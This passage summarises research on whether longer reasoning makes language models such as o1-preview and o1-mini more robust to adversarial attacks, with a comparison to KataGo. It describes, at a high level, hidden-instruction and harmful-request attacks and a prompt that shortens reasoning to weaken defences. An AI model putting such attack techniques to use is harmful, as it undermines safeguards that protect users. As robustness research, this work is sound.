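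*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar question for language models that reason step by step before they answer. The researchers attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. In one test, the attacker added text to an arithmetic problem to make the model answer 42. On tasks like this, with a clear right answer, attacks generally succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. More reasoning did little to stop a program that kept rephrasing requests for harmful information, which the researchers attribute partly to unclear boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Human attackers needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest,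 but about 16 at all three levels in between. The benefit also held only on average, since at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases.

Later tests found more conditions on when extra reasoning helps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning made smaller open-source models better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, but made models less robust if attackers could access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and proposes that it helps more when the attacked input is closer to the training data. KataGo's errors in unfamiliar positions are consistent with that proposal, but the comparison with games has limits. Unlimited search would eventually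 find the right move in Go, while longer reasoning isn't guaranteed to reach the right answer. Go also has a definite winner, whereas people can disagree about whether a model's answer breaks a rule. Finally, a Go opponent can't reduce KataGo's visits, but Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models, especially o1-mini, reason less and become easier to attack.
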